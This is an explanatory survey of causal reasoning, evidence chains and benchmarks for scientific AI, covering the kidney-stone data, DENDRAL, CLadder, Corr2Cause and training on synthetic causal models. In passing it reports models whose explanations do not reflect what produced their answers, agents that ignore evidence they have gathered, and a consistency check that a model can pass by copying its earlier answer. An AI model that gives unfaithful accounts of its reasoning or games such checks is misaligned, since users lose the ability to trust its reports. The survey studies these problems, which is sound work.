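# Causal reasoning, evidence chains and interpretability benchmarks for generative scientific AI, and how reliable these systems are

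## What does it mean for a scientific AI system to reason causally and show its evidence?

A generative scientific AI system is a model, together with any tools around it, that people use to produce scientific results by generating text, code, molecules or simulated measurements. Some of these systems are research agents, which are language models running in a loop. An agent acts (runs code, searches papers, requests an experiment), reads the result and acts again. The software around the model is called its scaffold. According to Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, a typical scaffold formats the prompts, routes the model's requests to the right tools, appends each result to the conversation and repeats until a stopping condition is met. Developers now design such agents to take on whole projects, from the hypothesis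 through the experiments to the manuscript.

Other systems learn from measurements instead of prose. A protein model trains on large collections of amino-acid sequences and then proposes new ones. A gene-activity model trains on readings of each gene's activity in many individual cells, then predicts the readings for a cell in a new condition, such as after a drug or the loss of one gene. These models output only a sequence or a column of numbers, without an argument to support it.

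Both kinds of system produce causal claims, often without anyone labelling them as causal. A recommendation to give a drug implies that the drug will change the outcome. A predicted reading for a cell that lacks a gene implies that removing the gene causes that reading, even though the training data may come mostly from cells that nobody altered. How much we should trust such a claim depends on how the system derived it from the data and whether a person can check how it did so.

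### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A low barometer reading is associated with rain, so a forecaster can use it to predict rain. P(rain | barometer = low) is the probability of rain on days when the barometer reads low. Forcing the needle down by hand is an intervention, and it does not change the chance of rain. The probability of rain under this intervention is written P(rain | do(barometer = low)), where do(X = x) means that someone set X to x from outside, as an experimenter does, instead of observing its value. A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already occurred. For example, if it rained on Tuesday, would it still have rained had the air pressure stayed high?

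Records of what happened give associations directly, but interventions and counterfactuals also require a model of what causes what. The usual choice is the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim, 2021) defines an SCM as having four parts: background variables whose values come from outside the model, variables that the model explains, a function that computes each explained variable from its direct causes and its background variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the model into a graph, which must contain no loops.

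A small SCM for the treatment of kidney stones has three equations:

- S = f₁(U₁): the size of the stone depends on background factors.
- T = f₂(S, U₂): the treatment depends on the size of the stone and on other things, such as the doctor's habits.
- R = f₃(T, S, U₃): recovery depends on the treatment, the size of the stone and chance.

The intervention do(T = A) replaces the model's second equation with "T = A" and leaves the other two unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow from stone size to treatment. This change is the only formal difference between observing that a patient received treatment A and giving the patient that treatment.

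Stone size in this model is a confounder, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. An analyst removes its influence by comparing patients whose stones are the same size. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and comparing only cases with the same value of a collider creates an error instead of removing one. Suppose that half of all studies are rigorous and half are surprising, with no connection between the two, and that journals publish any study that is at least one of them. Publication is then a collider. Every unsurprising published study is rigorous, but only half of the surprising ones are. A model trained on published studies would therefore pick up a negative link between surprise and rigour that does not exist across all studies.

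### The kidney-stone data of 1986

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986), a British study of 1,052 patients, compared several ways of removing kidney stones. Two of them make a standard example in causal inference. Treatment A is open surgery. Treatment B, percutaneous nephrolithotomy, reaches the stone through a small puncture. Each went to 350 patients, and a treatment counted as a success if after three months the stones had gone or had shrunk below 2 mm. Success rates split by the size of the stone, as Zhang and colleagues set them out, look like this:

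| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones (357 patients) | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones (343 patients) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients (700) | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A does better than treatment B on both small and large stones, but B does better overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because doctors could see how large the stones were and, as *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) recounts, preferentially gave the less invasive treatment B to patients with milder cases. Only 24% of the patients with small stones had treatment A, against 77% of those with large ones, so B's overall result mostly reflects patients who were easier to treat.

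The quantity a health service would want is P(R | do(T = A)), the success rate if everyone received A, and the same for B. The adjustment formula gets it from the observed data:

P(R | do(T = A)) = Σₛ P(R | T = A, S = s) × P(S = s)

The sum runs over the two sizes of stone. Two steps justify it, and each rests on the graph. Choosing a treatment cannot change how large the stone already was, so the mix of sizes under the intervention is simply the mix among all 700 patients. And if size is the only thing that influences both treatment and recovery, then within one size the patients who happened to get A show what A would do for any patient with stones of that size. Small stones make up 357 of 700 cases (0.51) and large stones 343 (0.49), so:

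- do(A): (0.931 × 0.51) + (0.730 × 0.49) = 0.833
- do(B): (0.867 × 0.51) + (0.688 × 0.49) = 0.779

Treatment A would cure about 83% of all patients and B about 78%. These happen to be nearly the raw percentages with the labels swapped. The formula uses the table's success rates for each stone size and changes only the weights. In the raw figures, small stones have a weight of 0.25 for A, because a quarter of A's patients had them, and 0.77 for B. In the formula, their weight is 0.51 for both treatments.

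The table alone cannot establish that this is the right calculation. Lu (2023), in *Causal Confirmation Measures*, describes a case where it would be wrong. Patients take a drug that lowers blood pressure, and an analyst splits them by blood pressure measured afterwards. Within each group, patients on the drug may do slightly worse because of a side effect, but overall they do better because the drug has moved many of them into the healthier group. Blood pressure here is a mediator, a step on the path from treatment to outcome, so adjusting for it would remove the drug's intended benefit from the estimate. The two cases could produce identical tables and differ only in whether the treatment affects the grouping variable or the grouping variable affects the treatment. Determining which is true requires medical knowledge or an experiment.

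The kidney-stone calculation also fails if there is a second confounder, for instance if frailer patients with either stone size tended to get one treatment. Assigning treatments at random would address this, because a patient's treatment would no longer depend on frailty or stone size. It would also be a discriminating experiment, one whose result differs depending on which of two explanations is true. If B is the better treatment, it should keep its lead under random assignment, and if it only got the easier patients, the lead should vanish. Even a perfect trial would leave counterfactuals about individuals open. Among patients with large stones, A fails in 27.0% of cases and B in 31.3%. The chance that A would have cured a patient whom B failed could be anything from 14% to 100%, depending on how many patients both treatments would fail.

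### Correct, evidenced and faithful

A person who asks an AI system the kidney-stone question may want three things: the correct answer, an evidence chain, and a faithful account of how the system reached the answer. An evidence chain is a recorded path that someone else can follow from the claim back to the paper, data, code or log that supports it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output, regardless of how plausible it sounds.

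A scientific AI system may reason causally or show its evidence without doing both. For example, three systems could each be asked which treatment would cure more patients if everyone received it.

The first model correctly answers "A", but it is reproducing the usual answer to a famous example that appeared many times in its training data. It cites nothing, and its explanation mentions a comparison within each stone size that it never carried out.

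The second answers "B", links to the 1986 abstract, copies the figures 289 of 350 and 273 of 350 accurately and attaches code that anyone can rerun. Every link in this chain is sound, but the answer is wrong because the figures describe an association and the question was about an intervention. Suppose the user had also mentioned a preference for B, and this remark tipped the output but was left out of the explanation. The explanation would then be unfaithful too, and checking every reference would reveal neither problem.

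The third answers "B" and says its reason is that newer and less invasive procedures usually do better. It used no data, but its explanation is faithful because that rule of thumb produced the answer. A doctor reading the explanation would know to ignore the recommendation.

A faithful account of a system's reasoning is useful mostly for predicting how the system will handle new cases. The first system will go wrong on a table that isn't in any textbook, and users can't predict this from its correct answer about kidney stones.

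A real test has found something close to the first system. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models synthetic data on a drink and people's health, changing only the brand name, which was either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". The drink was beneficial in some datasets and harmful in others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models, called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed, so they were right whenever the name happened to match the data. Their answers lacked evidence grounding, which means that an answer depends on the data supplied and changes when the evidence in them changes.

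### DENDRAL and the inspectable machine

DENDRAL, an early scientific AI program, had little gap between its answers and its explanations. A group at Stanford University first prototyped it in 1965, and it worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks a compound into charged fragments and records how many there are of each mass, and the chemist has to infer the molecule from these data.

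Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, describe the program's three stages. A planning stage checked the spectrum against known signatures of chemical groups and listed the groups that might be present and those that could not be. A generator then enumerated every chemically plausible structure compatible with those lists. A predictor computed the expected spectrum for each candidate, rejected candidates whose predicted spectrum conflicted with the real one, and ranked the rest by how well they matched. In a small contest, the program took two to five minutes per problem, while chemists took fifteen to forty. The program found the right structure on one problem where a postdoctoral fellow missed it, but missed the structure on another, which the fellow narrowed to two candidates.

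DENDRAL could be wrong, but its builders could inspect its steps to find out why. Buchanan and colleagues include a condensed dialogue between a chemist and a programmer in which the chemist notices peaks in a predicted spectrum that should not be there. The programmer reruns the example with a switch on that displays which major functions ran and what each returned. They see the program attempting a double rearrangement of the molecule where the chemist expected a single one, and after some time they trace the error to a basic misunderstanding by the programmer. The display was faithful by construction, since it came from the same functions that computed the answer. DENDRAL also kept its chemical knowledge in a separate store that people could edit without changing the rest of the code, a design that Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, count as the first of its kind.

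This approach kept DENDRAL narrow, because chemists had to supply the rules a few at a time, in sessions of an hour or two, which its builders called one of their biggest bottlenecks. A language model needs no such sessions because it learns statistical regularities from enormous amounts of text, but this also means it has no table of rules to inspect. An agent does leave a log of the code it ran and the results it received, but researchers can't tell from the log why the model took one step and not another. They have two partial substitutes for DENDRAL's switch. They can read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, though this text is also generated and may not faithfully reflect how the model reached that answer. They can also use mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by finding and altering the internal computations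 that produce it. Only the second method is available for protein and gene-activity models, because they write no reasoning.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different systems face the same test. It has construct validity if the score measures the ability it is said to measure. The branded drinks show how much this can depend on the choice of tasks. Du and colleagues paired each of the two names with each of the two true effects, which makes four cases. GPT-4o was right in both cases where the name and data agree and wrong in the other two. If the test had included only the first two cases, GPT-4o would have scored 100%, and a reader would have credited it with causal inference. A third model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, called the drink beneficial in all four cases, so it also scored 50%. Only the pattern of errors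 shows that one model followed the name and the other gave a constant answer.

The wording of a question also affects what a high score shows. In the easiest version of a question in the same benchmark, the model is told what the confounder is and instructed to adjust for it. In the hardest, it is asked only whether the treatment affects the outcome. A high score on the easiest version shows that a model can carry out an adjustment, but a scientist working without such a prompt usually has difficulty noticing that one is needed.

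Ríos-García and colleagues object that most scientific benchmarks measure only whether an agent completes a task, not how it does so. They ran agents more than 25,000 times across eight domains and examined the steps as well as the results. In 68% of the records they analysed, an agent gathered a piece of evidence and then didn't use it. The exact percentage deserves some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models the agents ran on, also labelled the steps. All three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

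Their study also reports pass^k, the probability that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, which is a stricter measure than the usual success rate. A system that succeeds four times in five has a pass^5 of about 33%. Pass^k is more relevant than the success rate for a laboratory that plans to rely on a result without repeating the work. On working out molecular structures from spectra, the same class of problem that DENDRAL's builders took on, pass^k fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

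## How can a generative model be made to reason causally?

Training a model on more data, a common response to poor benchmark results, may not help it answer causal questions, because data of the wrong kind can leave such a question open however much of it there is. Developers have to add something else, such as a causal assumption, the result of an intervention, or practice on artificial systems whose equations they wrote.

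### What observational data leave open

Suppose a biologist records whether two genes, X and Y, are active in each of many cells. Both are active in half the cells and neither is active in the other half. X may switch on Y, Y may switch on X, or a third gene may switch on both. All three explanations would produce the same data, so recording more cells in the same way would not help the biologist choose between them. An experiment could help. If X switches on Y, forcing X on in every cell would turn Y on in every cell. Under either of the other explanations, Y would stay active in only half of them.

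Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this problem is almost universal. They sort questions into three layers: association, intervention and counterfactual. A layer collapses into the one below it if every SCM that matches the true one on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that the SCMs for which this happens make up a vanishing share of all possible SCMs, just as a single point makes up a vanishing share of a line. One exception is a system in which X is a coin flip and Y always copies X, where experiments also determine all the counterfactuals. There are no exceptions for the step from association to intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions, observational data never determine all the interventional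 probabilities.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the three layers with an invented drug. When doctors decided treatment as usual, survival was 43 percentage points higher among patients who took the drug than among those who did not. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did. The counterfactual layer explains the discrepancy by showing that the doctors had mostly withheld the drug from patients it would not have helped. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived with the drug, while about 90% of the untreated survivors would have died with it. All these figures come from the full SCM. The patients' records alone would give only the 43 points, and even a randomised trial would not give the 2% or the 90%.

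The theorem limits what any person or machine can infer, regardless of computing power, but it applies only where no further assumptions are available. In the kidney-stone calculation, the graph supplied the missing assumption. A language model's training text also contains more than observational data, since it includes reports of trials and laboratory experiments. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out correct causal answers from a language model. It is a more direct problem for a gene-activity model trained only on readings from unaltered cells.

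### Causal parrots and adaptive agents

In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević and colleagues argued that language models answer causal questions by recitation. Text contains many sentences like "smoking causes cancer", and a model can learn which words go together in them without learning how smoking affects the lungs. The model's output sounds like causal knowledge because the correlations it has learned are between statements of causal fact. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, describe the argument's central device, the "meta SCM", as an explanation of why language models sometimes appear causal. The argument is a conjecture about where correct answers come from, and it does not prove that a language model could never work out a new causal relation. Recitation is also enough to answer questions about well-documented causal relations,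 such as whether smoking causes cancer.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In its setup, an agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a reward. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. If the regret is zero under every such change and every random mixture of changes, then in almost all environments one can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal graph, with all its probabilities, for every variable that affects the reward.

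The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether gene Y is active, without seeing the state of gene X or gene Y. An experimenter forces X on with probability q, and otherwise forces Y off. The chance that Y is active is then q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), so the best guess changes from "off" to "on" when this product passes one half. If the agent always guesses as well as possible and switches at q = 0.625, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Repeating the procedure with X forced off instead of on gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). If the two probabilities differ, X affects Y, and an observer can learn this from the agent's guesses without measuring Y.

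Richens and Everitt prove an approximate version for real agents, which are imperfect. Errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The model may also miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to decide well after any of these changes.

They make the strong assumptions that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable and that its decision does not affect the environment. The second assumption allows a system that classifies scans but excludes one that runs experiments, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. In the theorem, "learning a causal model" means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. The agent need not store a graph or be able to describe one. The theorem also does not show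 that any existing training method produces such an agent, and Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal structure that its training data leave undetermined.

The two positions are compatible. A system that only recites causal facts will do well on familiar questions, but the theorem implies that it must do badly under at least some changes to the environment. Because a high score on questions like those in the training data doesn't show whether a system reasons causally or only recites, a method for improving causal reasoning must be judged mainly on whether its gains carry over to unfamiliar problems.

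### Choosing a statistical method through a decision tree

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to borrow rules that statisticians already use. *Causal AI Scientist*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes an agent called CAIS that takes a table of data, a description of the data and a question in ordinary language. A language model interprets the description and then follows a decision tree to choose a statistical method. The first branch of such a tree might depend on whether researchers assigned the treatment at random. If they did, comparing averages is enough. If they didn't but measured everyone before and after the treatment, the agent could compare how much each group changed. With only one set of measurements, it might have to adjust for confounders, as in the kidney-stone example.

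CAIS then tests the assumptions of the chosen method against the data and picks another method if they fail. When adjusting for stone size, a sensible test is whether both treatments occur among patients with each size, since a group in which everyone had treatment A contains no information about B. In the 2025 workshop version of *Causal AI Scientist*, the agent ran the method before validating the result, while the later version checks the choice of method before computing the estimate.

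CAIS had the best average performance across model families on CauSciBench, a benchmark of synthetic and real studies. The models tested included GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But some frontier models did better with other prompts, so a fixed tree of methods may be most useful to models that would otherwise choose a poor method. The workshop version of CAIS also handled questions from textbooks, synthetic data and real datasets, which is some evidence of breadth. Any such agent is still limited to the methods in its tree.

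No test of the data can rule out every mistaken assumption. If nobody recorded a confounder, such as the patients' frailty in the kidney-stone example, an analysis can pass every check and still estimate the effect incorrectly.

### Training on systems with known equations

Training requires many questions with known answers, but the answer to a counterfactual question cannot be observed. If a patient received treatment A, no one can observe what would have happened with treatment B instead. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down a structural causal model (SCM), because a program can compute the answer to any causal question about it.

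Take the equation Y = 2X + U, where U stands for everything else that affects Y. Someone observes X = 1 and Y = 5 and asks what Y would have been if X had been 2. Pearl's procedure has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background factor from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U must be 3.
2. Intervention: set X to 2 and keep U at 3.
3. Prediction: compute Y = 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

Answering a question about a future intervention doesn't require abduction. Setting X to 2 in a new case gives Y = 4 + U, where U belongs to the new case and is still unknown. If U averages zero, the best prediction is 4, not 7.

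Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that earlier tests of language models often stated the value of every variable and so left out abduction, the step of inferring an unstated value from what was observed. Their own counterfactual problems leave one value unstated. In one example, an office lunch uses trays that cost $68 each with 14% off, plus an unstated fee per tray. Six trays come to $353.88, and the model must work out what eleven would have cost. The six discounted trays account for $350.88, so the fee must be 50 cents a tray and eleven would have cost $648.78. The interventional version of the problem states the fee. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of the interventional problems and 68.6% of the counterfactual ones.

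Most of the problems are short Python functions with a hidden number r. The model is given the code, one input and the resulting output, and has to work out what a different input would have produced. More than one answer may be possible. If a function returns the remainder when x × r is divided by 4, and an input of 2 gave 2, then r is odd and an input of 1 would have given 1 or 3. An exact match requires the model to list both.

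Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, a model wrote 24 solutions to each question, a program scored the final answers, and training made the successful solutions more likely. Both kinds of training used only short functions with if–else branches. The exact-match scores of the 7-billion-parameter model were:

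| Functions in the test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short branches, as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer, nested branches | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| While-loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced a large gain on familiar code, but the gain shrank as the code became less familiar and turned into a loss on while-loops. The model already scored near zero on while-loops, so its score had little room to fall, but a score that gives partial credit also fell, from 7.3% to 2.5%. The 3-billion-parameter model also got worse on loops, while the smallest one improved slightly. Reinforcement learning helped on every type of function at every model size. Its gains also carried over from code to word problems like the one about the lunch, unlike those from supervised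 fine-tuning.

The model trained by reinforcement learning still failed on more than 90% of the loops. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general reasoning model from 2025, scored 74.4% on them without any of this training. Its advantage was much smaller on functions with three hidden numbers, where it scored 42.3%.

Vashishtha and colleagues also had o4-mini grade the written solutions. On unfamiliar functions, the models with supervised fine-tuning tended to abandon abduction and instead assume an arbitrary value for r, try every possible value or split the problem into needless cases. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually followed the three steps and then made arithmetic mistakes. These grades apply to the written reasoning, which may not be what produced the answers. Using a larger model alone did not help with planning. Without either kind of training, the 7-billion-parameter model got better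 grades for planning than the 32-billion-parameter model on three of the four types of function.

#### Where reinforcement learning stops helping

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, found a less encouraging pattern on harder problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers during training. Each question in their dataset, RLCausal, gives the model a complete SCM with ten yes-or-no variables and asks for a probability at one of Pearl's three levels. The model earns the main part of the reward only if its answer is within 0.01 of the value computed by an exact solver, and the rest depends on the format. The training questions came from 80 SCMs and the test questions from 200 others.

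Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When training and test questions were at the same level of causal reasoning, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on association and intervention, but only for the two larger models. It did not beat supervised fine-tuning on counterfactuals at any size. When the levels differed, reinforcement learning did better for the two larger models.

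Part of this advantage comes from the design of the comparison. In the main experiments, the supervised models had to answer immediately, while the others could reason first. Reasoning alone makes a large difference. On association and intervention questions, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned but had no fine-tuning did better than a fine-tuned one that answered directly.

A plausible explanation for the failures is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that a model already produces some of the time, and the smallest model almost never completed a calculation correctly. After training, it often skipped the calculation and guessed. The larger models learned to sum over one or two variables at a time instead of writing out one enormous sum, and they made fewer errors such as treating an intervention as an observation.

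Counterfactuals in RLCausal require a twin network, which contains two copies of the graph, one for what happened and one for the altered case, with the same background factors feeding both. Lu and colleagues found no attempt to build one in the solutions they inspected, either before or after training, and adding instructions to the prompt made little difference. Vashishtha and colleagues' models did improve on counterfactuals, but on an easier task. They had to recover one or a few hidden numbers by algebra, whereas Lu and colleagues' models had to compute a probability distribution over many background factors and carry it into the altered case.

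#### Larger systems and other subjects

Both studies used systems from templates or a random generator. To get larger and more varied ones, *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) had language models write the SCMs as Python programs. The language model starts with one variable, then repeatedly plans how to connect a new one and writes the code for it, while software checks each addition. This worked better than writing the whole program at once, and the advantage grew with the number of variables. The same procedure can turn a written description into a program. Qwen2.5-7B correctly converted the NIH Stroke Scale, a points system for grading stroke severity, in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step and in 20 of 100 when it wrote everything at once.

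Astorga and colleagues guarded against lucky answers in two ways. Many of their training systems use meaningless four-letter names for the variables, so a model cannot rely on prior knowledge of smoking or tumours. The model also has to predict every variable in the system, not only the one in the question. Training on these programs improved performance on unseen medical content, systems described in prose, and benchmarks built by other researchers. The trained models also outperformed larger models from the same family without this training, and a model could improve by training on systems it had written.

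This is the broadest transfer of the three studies, but the stroke scale shows a risk in extending the method to real subjects. If a language model mistranslates a description, the program will still compute an answer to every question, and training will reward the wrong answers. A scoring system is also easy to translate because its rules are already explicit, whereas few biological processes come with a complete set of rules.

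All three studies give the model the equations or rules of the system, except for any hidden values. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't prevent a model from solving such a task, because the prompt already contains the causal information. The training can make a generative model better at deriving the consequences of a causal model. But the biologist with two correlated genes has no equations to put in the prompt and must first do the hard part, which is finding them.

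### Checking an answer by reversing a change

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces double counterfactual consistency, which tests a model's reasoning without a structural causal model (SCM) or known counterfactual answers. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. For example, if a baker sells 12 loaves at $3 each, the takings are $36. At $4 they would be $48, and with the price back at $3 they should be $36 again. If the first and third answers differ, the software discards the attempt and the model starts over. The two answers agreed after 3.97 attempts on average.

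Lin and colleagues tested this approach on six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. It substantially improved most models' accuracy on school maths problems with an added condition or a distracting detail. The Qwen models did worse on the problems with distracting details when the prompt included worked examples, apparently because the examples disrupted their usual way of reasoning. Removing the examples improved their results. The approach was less reliable on altered programming problems, where the Llama models improved but the others got worse. On the original maths problems, it did little or no better than giving the model examples.

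Agreement between the first and third answers is weak evidence of causal reasoning because the check leaves out the second. A model that answers $50 for the changed price still passes if its first and third answers are both $36. It can also pass by copying its first answer, which is usually still visible when it writes the third. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this danger when they use agreement as a training reward. They stop training early to limit it, and suggest running the three steps separately where the danger matters more.

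The altered maths problems also state every quantity needed, so the solver does not have to infer anything hidden from what happened. Under Vashishtha and colleagues' definition, this makes them interventional questions in counterfactual wording. The method may catch careless answers, but its results have not shown that small models can perform abduction.

### Taking the choice of graph away from the language model

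Roy and Parbhoo argue that a language model should not choose between causal graphs. Their theorem treats the model as a function that scores each possible answer, and it assumes "lazy" training, in which the model's internal representations of its inputs stay almost fixed. The scores of two answers with nearly identical representations can then differ by at most Bκ√(2δ), where δ measures how dissimilar the representations are, κ limits their size and B limits the weights applied to them. With d variables, a description of all the correlations has roughly d² statements, but the part that separates two similar graphs stays short. They therefore estimate that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d², so the maximum score difference shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

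The bound follows from the assumption, but the assumption may not describe how developers train large models. As Roy and Parbhoo recognise, it excludes networks that learn new representations. The theorem is a reason to expect trouble with large graphs under one kind of training, which is much narrower than what their title claims.

Their alternative is Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO), which leaves the language model unchanged and works as follows:

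1. The language model reads a list of correlations and independences and proposes several candidate graphs. Each starts with the same probability.
2. An ordinary program finds the most informative yes-or-no question on which the graphs disagree, such as "If someone sets A, does C change?"
3. The language model answers this question three times, and the program takes the majority answer.
4. The program multiplies the probability of each graph that predicted the answer by 0.9 and that of every other graph by 0.1, then rescales them to add up to 1.
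5. The loop repeats until one graph clearly leads or 20 rounds have passed.

Suppose the candidates are a chain, A → B → C, and a fork, A ← B → C. Setting A changes C in the chain but not in the fork. If the answer to "Does setting A change C?" is "yes", the probability of the chain rises from 50% to 90%. A second "yes" to a question that distinguishes the two graphs raises it to almost 99%.

A-CBO greatly improved scores on Corr2Cause, a benchmark of questions about graphs with up to six variables. Roy and Parbhoo report that F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false relations, rose from 34.2 to 93.2 for GLM-5.1 and from 26.8 to 72.6 for the much older LLaMA-7B. A version of LLaMA-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples scored 92.0.

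Roy and Parbhoo also report that A-CBO works on graphs with 7 to 24 variables, where it beat fine-tuned models by a growing margin. The correct answer to every question in this larger test is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the method can find causes in large systems. They also report GLM-5.1's average accuracy inconsistently, as 83.2% in one place and 86.0% in another.

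A more basic problem is that nobody sets A in a real system. The "experiment" is another question to the same language model, which has only the original list of correlations to go on. The chain and the fork imply exactly the same correlations and independences, so that list cannot settle whether C would change. Roy and Parbhoo use this pair as an example and wrongly say that such data can distinguish the two graphs. Background knowledge cannot help either, because the variables in the benchmark are just letters. When the model still answers "yes", the program counts this as evidence. Asking again doesn't solve the problem, because a model that is wrong once is likely to be wrong in the same way the next time.

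Much of the large gain on Corr2Cause might come from listing candidate graphs and having a program work out their consequences. The benchmark asks whether a claim holds in every graph that fits the correlations, which can be answered without an experiment. Roy and Parbhoo test each unchanged model with the whole procedure and with none of it, so their results cannot separate this effect from that of the simulated experiments. The procedure would be better justified if a laboratory answered the questions in step 3. It would then be a standard form of Bayesian experimental design, and each answer would add information that the correlations lack.

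## How well do models handle causal questions when the data are supplied?

Scientists often have to answer causal questions from data that others have collected. Some benchmarks imitate this by stating every relevant number or correlation in a short text, so the model only has to reason. Others supply a table of measurements, and the model also has to choose and apply a statistical method. Current models do very well on one of the best-known text tests, but it is unclear how much of their success comes from causal reasoning.

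### Questions in text alone

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a program that writes yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. It picks a causal graph, assigns probabilities to the variables and turns both into a short story. For example, a model might get a description of which variables affect which, along with recovery rates of 40% without a treatment and 60% with it, and have to answer whether the treatment makes recovery more likely. The program computes the correct answer from the graph.

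Early models did little better than chance, and Jin and colleagues concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality". Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the program to generate 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 71.0% correctly. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scored 81.4% when it had to answer immediately and 94.7% when it could reason first. The later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% with reasoning.

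These scores are about as high as the test can usefully measure. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked 50 CLadder questions for missing information, ambiguous wording and wrong answers, and found problems in eight. If that rate held for the whole benchmark, a model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on the others would score about 92%.

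Corr2Cause, also by Jin and colleagues, tests whether a model can infer causal relations from a list of correlations. For example, suppose that A, B and C are the only variables, A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A and C are independent. The model should conclude that A directly causes B, because a chain through B or a common cause at B would make A and C correlate, which leaves only A → B ← C.

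Only about 15% of the claims in Corr2Cause are valid, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 85% of the time. Researchers therefore report F1 rather than accuracy. GPT-4 originally scored 29.1, against 20.4 for random guessing. Fine-tuned models scored far higher, but their scores dropped when the wording changed. One fell from 94.7 to 55.5 on paraphrased questions, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when the variables were renamed.

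Reasoning models have since improved on GPT-4's score without fine-tuning. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for inferring a graph from independences. The model first works out which variables have a direct link, then finds the colliders, orients as many of the other arrows as it can and checks the claim against the result. o3-mini scored 66.3 with all the steps in one prompt and 83.8 with a separate prompt for each step. An ordinary program can run the PC algorithm on such questions without mistakes, so these scores mainly measure how reliably a model follows a procedure it is given.

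The o3-mini model dates from early 2025 and is well behind today's best models. Results for newer ones are scarce. In 2026, Roy and Parbhoo still used GPT-4, which is more than three years old, as their example of a large proprietary model.

CausalProbe-2024 uses ordinary prose instead of probabilities or lists of correlations. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built it from news published after 1 January 2024 and describe it in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each question supplies some background and asks the model to choose a cause or an effect. To illustrate a difficulty for models, Chi and colleagues asked one about the effect of developing railway stations as social hubs. It answered that this would improve access to public transport, which is a familiar benefit of stations but has little to do with making them social hubs.

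The benchmark has an easy version, a hard version with misleading causal relations, and a version in which several answers may be correct. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models in the original study, scored below 70% on the hard version, and Llama 2 7B got about half right. All four models are now more than two years old.

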